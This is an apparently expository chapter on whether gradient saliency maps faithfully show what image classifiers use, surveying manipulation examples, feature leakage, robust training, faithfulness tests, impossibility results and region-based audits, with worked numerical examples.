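A hospital that buys a classifier may receive the maps from the company that built it. The company benefits if the maps look right, and it can make them look right without changing the classifier's predictions on ordinary images.

Suppose the watermark is one white pixel with value w, which is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it is not. The network adds 5w to the cat score, so the pixel's derivative is 5 and it shows up brightly in the map. The supplier could replace 5w with

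5 × [ReLU(2w − 0.5) − ReLU(2w − 1.5)]

This also equals 0 when w is 0 and 5 when w is 1, so every photograph keeps its score. But the derivative is now zero in both cases, because without the watermark both ReLUs are inactive, and with it both are active and their slopes cancel. The pixel goes dark in the gradient map, although the classifier relies on it as much as before.

A supplier could also put a pattern of its choice into the map. The corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are always black, so if black is 0, extra weights on those pixels add nothing to any score but still appear in the gradient. The supplier could also add the same function of the image to every class score, which changes the gradient of each score but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

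Weight randomisation would not expose any of this. Random weights would destroy the supplier's arrangement, the maps would change, and the method would pass.

Even a supplier who doesn't alter the network can choose which output to differentiate, which method and brightness cap to use, and which example images to show. A buyer who has the weights can make these choices independently and compare several methods. Integrated gradients from a black baseline would attribute the full 5 points of the hidden watermark's effect to the watermark, because the slope is 10 over half of the path from 0 to 1. A buyer who can run the network but has no access to its weights can black out the corner and see the cat score fall by 5. But a buyer who receives only finished pictures can't tell whether a map has been doctored.

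## Do the largest gradients fall on the features the model uses?

A map can pass the randomisation tests and still have its largest values on pixels the network doesn't use. To check for this, researchers need to know already how the network uses the image. They have arranged this by altering a network in ways that provably don't change its predictions, and by building images in which only one part contains information about the label.

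### Same predictions, different score gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding any function g of the image to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The numerator and denominator of the softmax formula are both multiplied by exp(g), which cancels. But the addition does change the gradient of each score, by adding the gradient of g to it.

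Suppose a photograph has two pixels, x1 on the animal and x2 in the corner. The cat score is 3·x1 and the dog score is x1, so only the animal matters. At the image (0.5, 0.5), three versions of this classifier compare as follows:

| Added to both scores | Cat score | Dog score | Cat probability | Gradient of cat score | Gradient of cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | (3, 0) | (0.39, 0) |
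| 10·x2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.73 | (3, 10) | (0.39, 0) |
| −3·x1 | 0 | −1 | 0.73 | (0, 0) | (0.39, 0) |

Adding 10·x2 makes the corner the brightest part of the cat map, and adding −3·x1 removes the animal from it, even though the answer depends only on the animal. The probability gradient is the same in all three rows because it depends on the difference between the two score gradients, which is always (2, 0). Mapping that difference directly avoids both these misleading maps and the shrinking of probability gradients at high confidence.

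Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last feature maps, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to all 1,000 class scores. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities didn't change. Because the alteration has no effect on the loss, further training would not undo it.

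This shift doesn't affect probability gradients, but other manipulations can. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapid, shallow ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Such a ripple would be hard to find by testing ordinary images, since it repeats several times between one stored brightness level and the next. They also note that the loss and its gradient are close to zero for images the network classifies confidently, so small irregularities left over from training could dominate a gradient map of the loss for those images.

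The argument proves that predictions don't determine score gradients, and that nothing in the usual loss would prevent training from adding a large g to the scores. It doesn't prove that ordinary training does so.

### Score gradients as a model of the data

If training leaves g free, it is odd that the score gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. They treat exp(cat score) as proportional to a probability density, which is high for arrays of pixels that are common among cat pictures and low for those that are rare. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule converts such densities into the probability of each class, and the resulting formula is softmax. The constant of proportionality doesn't depend on the image, so

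gradient of the cat score = gradient of log p(image | cat)

where p is the network's implicit density. On this reading, a bright pixel is one where a small change would make the picture more or less typical of cats. That is a different matter from telling cats from dogs. Sharpening the fur might make a picture more typical of both animals and raise both scores equally, so the fur would be bright in both maps without affecting the choice between them.

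To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second had an extra term, called score matching, that pulls the implicit density towards the real distribution of images. The third had a term that pushes the density away from that distribution, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. The researchers then generated pictures by following each network's gradients and had a separate classifier label them. The classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of pictures from the ordinary network, 73% with score matching, 16% with the term that pushes the density away and 80% with the gradient penalty.

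They also ran a deletion test, which blanks pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how the output changes. They blanked the pixels each map ranked least important, so a good map should leave accuracy high. The networks with better densities had better maps by this measure. More surprisingly, maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that the ordinary network didn't need.

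Ordinary gradients may be a poor guide to the network they come from, or any map that finds the object may score well on the test, whichever network produced it. Either would be a problem for someone who wants a map to show what one particular classifier does. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that practitioners avoid score gradients, or use them only with networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty. In the main experiment, score matching lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%, and the gradient penalty lowered it to 76.6%.

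The experiments support a link between a network's implicit density and how its maps look, but an ordinary network's implicit density models real images poorly. It was higher for noisy images than for real ones. The network's gradients may therefore describe both typical cats and the decision badly.

### One digit and one distraction

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a data set called BlockMNIST, in which the location of the useful information is known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square crossed by lines, whatever the label, so it carries no information about the label.

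Shah and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images, which they could do only by using the digit. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions.

The gradient maps of both networks nevertheless highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted the null block because the digit appears in that position in other images, and they called this *feature leakage*. As a control, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The maps for these networks highlighted the digit but not the null block. These networks had also not learned to recognize digits at the bottom, since their accuracy dropped to about 55% when the digit was there.

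A smaller version of the task shows how leakage arises. The input is ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is the label, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five always equals the label. The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five positions, whichever one holds the signal, and 0 at the other five. A linear classifier can't single out the position that holds the signal, because its gradient is the same for every input. A neural network could, but Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution of the kind training tends towards in which the gradients are equally large at every position where the signal could occur. Networks they trained on the ten-number task behaved this way.

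The derivative is correct, as it was for the linear watermark detector, because drawing part of a digit in the null block would change the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a person looking at the map would conclude that the crossed square mattered to the prediction. In the map for a photograph, a bright patch over carpet could mislead in the same way if cats appear in that position in other training images.

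However, the null block seems to have had some effect on the networks' scores, though rarely enough to change the predicted label. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation all highlighted it too. So did maps made by covering one patch at a time, which measure actual changes in the output.

### Training against small changes

Shah and colleagues got very different maps from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial training* protects a classifier against tiny changes to an image that are designed to make it fail. For each training image, a program searches for the change within a small limit ε that raises the loss most, usually by taking repeated small steps along the gradient of the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of networks trained this way marked only the digit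 and not the null block, and accuracy stayed at 99.99%.

The ten-number task helps explain why. Suppose the signal is +1 and an adversary may shift every number by up to 0.35. Lowering each of the first five by 0.35 changes their sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the simple classifier gives the wrong answer. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and moving every other number 0.35 closer to zero. The attack then lowers the signal to 0.65, which the network reduces to 0.30, and the four empty positions contribute nothing. The ReLUs at those positions are inactive, so only the signal has a nonzero gradient.

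Shah and colleagues trained networks against shifts of 0.35, and those networks had gradients like this. They could not prove that adversarial training always produces such gradients, but they conjectured an exact form for the solution and proved that its gradient falls on the signal alone. The clearer map in this example is accurate. It is clearer because the robust network computes a different function, which doesn't depend on the faint trace of signal in an empty position that the simple classifier responds to.

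### Why robust gradients look like the object

On photographs, adversarial training also makes gradients look more like the objects in the picture. Researchers call these *perceptually aligned gradients*. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019), following the gradient for many steps towards another class produced a grainy version of the original photograph with an ordinary network, but a picture resembling the new class with an adversarially trained one.

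Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce one whole object, while less noise scattered parts of the object around the image. Since the effect doesn't require adversarial training, it may be a general property of robust classifiers.

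Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the *data manifold*, the small set of pixel arrays that look like real images. Most random changes to a photograph add static and move it off the manifold. A few, such as a slight change in the shape of an ear, stay close to it. A classifier is *off-manifold robust* if changes that leave the manifold affect its output much less than changes along it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, this is equivalent to having a gradient that points almost entirely along the manifold. Following such a gradient changes a picture in the ways real pictures vary, so the gradient looks meaningful.

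Robust training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change, so it isn't obvious why it should have this effect. The proposed explanation is that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, because those separate the classes, and it would lose accuracy without that sensitivity. No training image contains static, so training removes sensitivity to static first, with no loss of accuracy.

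They tested this by applying three kinds of robust training, in increasing amounts, to networks that classify small photographs. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Without robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. Moderate robust training reduced sensitivity off the manifold while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients looked most natural at this level. With too much robust training, the classifiers also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less natural again.

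Srinivas and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether gradients looked right, so they compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generator that has learned the distribution of images. For the comparison they used a similarity measure known to agree well with human perception. They also acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

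They divide each image into a *signal*, which carries information about the label, and a *distractor*, which doesn't, and prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal. In a test on handwritten digits with the letter A added to every class as a distractor, an adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. Maps from robust networks should therefore highlight fewer irrelevant features, which reduces false alarms. But a watermark that appears only on cat photographs carries information about the label, so by this definition it belongs to the signal, and there is no reason to expect robust training to remove it from the map or to stop the classifier from relying on it.

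### Clearer maps and people's trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with *feature-map smoothing*. After the network's first block of layers, they blur each feature map slightly, mix the blurred maps using learned weights and add the result to the originals. They aim to suppress rapid fluctuations that make the gradient unstable.

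The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). On all three, adversarial training concentrated the gradient in fewer pixels and made the gradient maps change less when the researchers added noise to the image. But it also made the maps less stable relative to the output: they changed more for a given change in the class scores. Smoothing reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The ordinary network's plain gradients were the most stable by this measure on every data set.

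Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students didn't know which network had produced which map. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The deletion scores in the table come from a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a higher score means that accuracy falls faster:

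| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Deletion score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Deletion score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Deletion score, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
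| Enough information (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the smoothed network as the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. They described the ordinary maps as too noisy. One comment was that the smoothed maps matched the object better.

The students trusted classifications more when shown maps from the adversarially trained networks, even though those networks made about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on unaltered images from the two data sets the students saw. The adversarially trained networks do resist attacks far better, which could also be a reason to trust them. But the students had only the maps to go on, and they liked these maps because they were clear and fit the object. By those criteria, they would have rated a map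 lower for showing that a network relied on the background.

The deletion scores rose far less than the ratings did on these two data sets, so there is little evidence that the clearer maps were much more faithful. The scores are also hard to compare, because the three columns come from three different networks, which may react differently to missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret note the same problem with their own comparison, and they added the experiment with one shared network to avoid it.

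A robust network's map can be both clear and correct, but it doesn't help check an ordinary classifier already in use, because that classifier might rely on features that adversarial training removes.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Without a data set like BlockMNIST, researchers usually test a map by changing the pixels it ranks highly. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three such tests. A deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. An insertion test copies only those pixels onto a black image and measures how far the probability rises. The third test copies them onto an image of another class.

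As with blurring, a large change in the output may be a reaction to the unnatural image. He and colleagues give an example from a classifier for finding security flaws in program code, where the features are words instead of pixels. The classifier initially put the probability that the code was vulnerable at 100%. Deleting the 20% of words with the highest gradient scores lowered the probability by 72%. Deleting the words that integrated gradients scored highest lowered it by almost the same amount, although the words were quite different. Deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88%, so by this test a random choice was the best explanation.

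If a tester measures the class score instead of the probability, the result again depends on the function g. In the two-pixel example with 10·x2 added, blanking the corner lowers the cat score by 5 but leaves the probability at 0.73, so a map that wrongly marks the corner would do very well on the test. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

He and colleagues propose tests that avoid damaged images. In one, they train a network on images with a small added pattern that it can use as a shortcut, and save copies of the network during training. As the network learns to respond to the pattern, a faithful method should place more of its top-ranked pixels there. In one example, the share of the pattern covered by the largest gradients had a correlation of 0.98 with the network's response. The correlation was 0.61 for LIME, which fits a simple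 linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an image. This is encouraging for gradients, though a conspicuous pattern that the network has learned to respond to is easy to find.

*Remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR, also deletes pixels but tries to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the deleted pixels were important, accuracy should drop. Shah and colleagues report that in the original ROAR experiments, plain gradients and several other methods did no better than random rankings.

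For a more direct comparison, Shah and colleagues trained one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark useful pixels. It was positive for a simple network on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one on pictures of clothing. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was negative whenever the researchers kept less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive on all four data sets.

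This is a poor result for ordinary gradients, but retraining tests what can be learned from the data, not what the original network used. Suppose a classifier identifies cats entirely by a watermark, and its map correctly marks the watermark. When the tester deletes the watermark from every image and retrains, the new network learns to recognise the cat itself. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map fails the test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the new network learns the same features as the old one, and that it is useless when many features carry the same information. The shape of the deleted area could also reveal the label, because deleting the pixels marked by a map that outlines the animal leaves a hole shaped like the animal.

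They turned to BlockMNIST because of these weaknesses. Retraining had shown a problem on ordinary photographs, and with the artificial images they could see what the problem was.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Methods with better mathematical properties than plain gradients don't necessarily avoid these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular properties don't help with questions about how a model behaves near an image.

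Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, as before, requires the attributions to add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which adds features in different orders and averages the change each one causes. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

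The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy this.

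Four invented models with a single pixel show what goes wrong. The pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, so completeness fixes the attribution as the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0:

| How the output changes as the pixel brightens | Attribution | Slope at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 by 0.4, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 at 0.8, and keeps rising | 1 | 1.25 |
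| Rises from 0 to 1 at 0.4, then falls through 0 at 0.8 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Stays at 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

You can't tell from an attribution of 0 or 1 whether a small change to the pixel would have any effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every pair of local behaviours someone might want to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same attribution.

They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model that responds, and the specificity the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model that doesn't. Then

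sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives a sum of exactly 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with random a, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under the conditions they set.

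Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three image collections. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted which changes affected the output most. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME on images, although these three did better on some tabular datasets. The poor result for plain gradients on images is the more worrying one for gradient maps, because the theorem doesn't predict it. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables are simpler, so their derivatives remain informative over a wider range. However, one pixel usually has very little effect on an image classifier, and viewers look at whole regions, so a method could fail this test and still point to the right part of the picture.

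Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is always a reliable test of whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. It can fail for larger changes when the output is saturated, as in the first model in the table. If the input is a single pixel, integrated gradients give the exact effect of turning it black. For an image with many pixels, the values add up to the exact effect of turning them all black, but each pixel's value may not match the effect of removing that pixel.

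Two other results trace the difficulty to correlated features, which carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use such features differently. If one network relies on a cat's left ear and another on its right, a faithful ranking has to differ between them.

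### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can find out how it behaves near an image by trying nearby images. Suppose one wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output can't change faster than L times the change in the pixel. Trying n random values gives no false alarms, and it detects the effect with a probability of at least

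1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the pixel and L = 1, the bracket is 0.6, so five runs detect the effect with a probability of about 92%. If the pixels can vary independently, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for a probability above 90% with ten pixels of a watermark. For the 484 pixels of a small square watermark, no practical amount of computing would be enough.

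Most people checking a classifier want to know whether the prediction would change without the watermark, and don't need to know about every combination of pixel values. They can replace all 484 pixels with a plausible background, which takes one run per image, or a few runs with different backgrounds. A gradient map can suggest which region to replace. On a BlockMNIST image, the map would wrongly highlight the crossed square, but one run with that block blanked would usually show that the prediction doesn't depend on it.

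## How is a map compared with what the model was expected to use?

Someone who looks at a map before deciding where the bright pixels should be can easily find a reason why they make sense. The check is stricter if that person writes down the expectation first and then measures how well the map fits it. A careful version has five steps:

1. State what the label should depend on and mark that region in each image with a box or an outline. Mark any suspect content, such as a watermark, separately.
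2. Choose the images and the class. Include images with and without the suspect content, and some that the model gets wrong.
3. Compute all the maps with the same method, output and scaling.
4. Measure how much of each map falls inside each marked region, and compare the result with chance or with a model known not to use the suspect content.
5. Edit the images to remove or add the content that the maps point to, and record whether the predictions change.

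### Measuring the watermark demonstration

For its cat and dog classifiers, Google PAIR drew the smallest rectangle that contains the watermark, selected the 0.5% of pixels with the highest squared gradients, and calculated the share of them inside the rectangle. The cut-off is strict because most gradient values are close to zero. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.5% is about 250 pixels. If the rectangle covered 1% of the image, a random map would put two or three of those pixels inside it.

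The demonstration compares models trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% and 100% of the cat photographs. Each model classifies cats and dogs with and without the watermark. The 0% model gets all the cats and nearly all the dogs right. The 100% model mistakes many unwatermarked cats for dogs and many watermarked dogs for cats. Most of its selected pixels lie inside the rectangle, though this is less clear on images without a watermark, and a few maps of misclassified cats don't mark the corner at all.

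The 50% model is harder to diagnose. When it mistakes a watermarked dog for a cat, most of the selected pixels are in the watermark. It also mistakes many unwatermarked cats for dogs, but very few of the maps for those images highlight the empty corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are not very good at highlighting what is missing.

The corner may be dark because the gradient measures the effect of changing each pixel separately, and changing one pixel of an empty corner can't create a watermark, which is a pattern of many pixels. Similarly, in the darker three-pixel image, raising both pixels changed the score even though each pixel's derivative was zero. Google PAIR also suggests that the 50% model, which learned from both animals and watermarks, may misclassify an unwatermarked cat because it learned cats poorly, in which case the dark corner is correct. A tester could check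 this by pasting a watermark onto the misclassified cat. If the model still predicts "dog", the missing watermark did not cause the error.

### Choosing a measure and a comparison

The share of a map inside a region depends on the region's size. Suppose the animal covers 40% of the image and receives 60% of the map's total brightness. Three common measures give:

| Measure | This map | An evenly bright map |
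|---|---|---|
| Share of total brightness on the animal | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average on the animal ÷ average over the whole image | 1.50 | 1 |
| Average off the animal ÷ average on the animal | 0.44 | 1 |

A share of 0.60 would be poor if the animal filled 70% of the image, because an evenly bright map would score 0.70. The other two measures correct for area, but a small watermark barely changes an average over the whole background. Comparing the brightest value on the animal with the brightest value off it would reveal the watermark, but a single stray pixel could also determine the result.

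Even after correcting for area, some attribution methods give high values to anything conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. Depending on the condition, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks from the 80/20 condition relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on both animals.

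In all three conditions, however, average importance in the watermarked area was about twice the average for the whole image. On the same photographs without a watermark, importance in that area was about average. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the attribution method. Whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structure in the image determines the attributions far more than what the model has learned does.

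The result may not apply to plain gradients, which they didn't test. Their five methods include integrated gradients, which multiply by pixel values, and the watermark made pixels brighter. When they reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, several methods gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. The watermark also had some effect on networks trained without it. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half had a watermark, so some of the importance may have been real. But someone who saw only one network's maps would have had little chance of telling whether it had learned the shortcut, so the check needs a comparison like Google PAIR's 0% model.

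### What location leaves open

Even when nearly all of a map's brightness is on the cat, the map doesn't show whether the model uses the cat's colour, texture or shape, because the same pixels carry all three. Google PAIR's colour-based model would pass any test that only checks where the map is bright. To find out which feature matters, one has to change the cat's colour while keeping its outline, or change its outline while keeping its colour, and run the model again.

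Brightness outside the object isn't necessarily a fault either. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this with computer-generated pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. One version showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other used random surroundings. Networks trained with matching surroundings usually put a smaller share of the attribution on the sign than networks trained with random ones.

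The differences in attribution were small and depended on the method. Kernel SHAP put 63.3% of the attribution on the sign for a network trained with matching surroundings and 65.9% for one trained with random surroundings. Grad-CAM gave the opposite order, with 58.7% for the first network and 54.7% for the second. When the test images also had matching surroundings, the networks trained that way were more accurate, but by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, since every network was already above 99%. This small gain supports the claim that using the background can be legitimate.

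The choice of classes had a larger effect on the share. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on triangular signs alone, the share for those signs rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. They suggest that a network that has to distinguish triangles from circles benefits from using the sign's outline against the background. If so, attribution just outside the sign reflects the use of shape, which most people would want.

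Elsewhere, the background is plainly harmful. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tests networks that identify vehicles in radar images. With the vehicle removed, accuracy was still 75.6% on scenes from the training data, but only 6.9% on new scenes. Removing the background instead raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%. Ordinary photographs fall in between. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), removing the natural background lowered the accuracy of 35 models by about 12 to 16 points, so they relied mainly on the object but also benefited from its context. A map can't show whether that is acceptable, because it depends on where the classifier will be used.

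The marked region may also describe the legitimate evidence poorly. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one image patch at a time and divided the largest effect outside ImageNet's box around the object by the largest effect inside it. For correctly classified pictures of a space bar, this ratio averaged 4.99 in one model. They treat values above 1 as evidence of spurious correlations but acknowledge that the box is only a proxy. The rest of the keyboard lies outside the space bar's box, yet it is reasonable evidence of a space bar. In the rapeseed class, one box contains a few plants and another the whole field, so the same behaviour could give a ratio above 1 on one picture and below 1 on the other.

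### "Why dog?" and "why dog rather than cat?"

The expected region also depends on the question. For "why dog?", one maps the gradient of the dog score, and for "why dog rather than cat?", the difference between it and the gradient of the cat score. Suppose these are the derivatives at two pixels:

| Pixel | Dog score | Cat score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur on the back | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 2 | −1 | 3 |

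The fur is brighter in the dog map but doesn't appear in the difference map. Both maps describe the same model, but someone who expected it to use the muzzle would be disappointed by the dog map and satisfied by the difference map.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of comparison from the level of detail. Changing "why husky?" to "why husky and not shih-tzu?" changes the comparison, and changing it to "why dog?" changes the level of detail. Fur texture may matter for telling a husky from a shih-tzu but not for telling a dog from a cat. If a classifier has a class for each breed but none for "dog", the tester has to combine the breeds' scores, for example by adding their probabilities.

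A map that compares two classes also needs its own test. Elisha and colleagues black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map marks what separates a sports car from a convertible, removing those pixels should close or reverse the gap. A test that tracks only the sports-car probability would also give a high score to a map of the wheels, which both kinds of car have.

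### Combining maps from many images

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps, and a few chosen examples may miss a signal that occurs in one image out of ten. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel works only if the content is always in the same place. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead average over named parts of the image. A segmentation program finds parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and each part gets the value

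|sum of the map's values in the part ÷ number of pixels in the part|

They rank the parts within each image and average each part's rank over all the images that contain it. The formula takes the absolute value last, so positive and negative values within a part cancel. For plain gradients, whose signs can depend on the background's brightness, taking absolute values first would be safer.

Hinns and Martens tested these *segment attribution tables* on networks that tell horses from zebras. They put watermarks in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs, varied the proportion, and trained a network on each version. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. On a test set in which every image had a watermark, the watermark ranked clearly among the influential parts once at least 15% of the training zebras had one. The difference in accuracy between watermarked and clean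 test images stayed small until the proportion passed 25%, then grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, while the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. At 50 points, the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every clean one as a horse.

All the networks received the same test images, so the watermark's conspicuousness can't explain why its rank changed from one network to the next. This makes the result more convincing than a high rank for a single network. The result still depends on the list of parts, to which Hinns and Martens added "watermark" themselves. A tester who hadn't suspected a watermark might have left it out.

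An average over a whole data set can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start with an attribute they suspect is a shortcut, such as the background in photographs of birds. They compare the network under audit with a reference network, trained on data in which the attribute is about equally common for both labels, and with a network that predicts the attribute.

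For each image, they divide all three maps into a grid and rank the cells by attribution. They then remove whatever the reference network's ranking predicts from the rankings of the audited network and the attribute network. If the remainders are similar, the audited network emphasises the same places as the attribute network, beyond what the task explains. A program sorts the resulting maps into recurring patterns called *shortcut groups*, of which there are usually eight.

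Achara and colleagues applied this to five data sets that they had deliberately biased. One network had learned to classify hair colour from photographs in which most blond people were women. It misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one of its shortcut groups. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people. The researchers also used half of the test images to learn the groups and their error rates, then used these to rank the other half by risk of error. In every data set, the riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors.

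This would help an auditor decide which images to inspect first. But anyone who already knows the attribute could find the blond men by comparing accuracy across subgroups. The maps add the location of the suspected evidence. For one bird classifier, masking an eighth of the image where the maps located evidence for the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. Masking an equal area of random cells lowered it by 8.7 points, and masking the shortcut regions raised it by 1.3. On tissue samples from different hospitals, masking the shortcut regions lowered accuracy and widened the gap between subgroups. Differences in staining or scanner can affect the whole image, so there may be no region to remove.

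### Removing or adding the suspected object

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, give an example of a plain gradient map that hides a shortcut. In a photograph of a tennis player, the network relied on the person to detect the racket. When they removed the person, the network no longer detected the racket, and when they removed only the racket, it still reported one. The map for the original photograph could lead a viewer to think that the network finds the racket without relying on the person.

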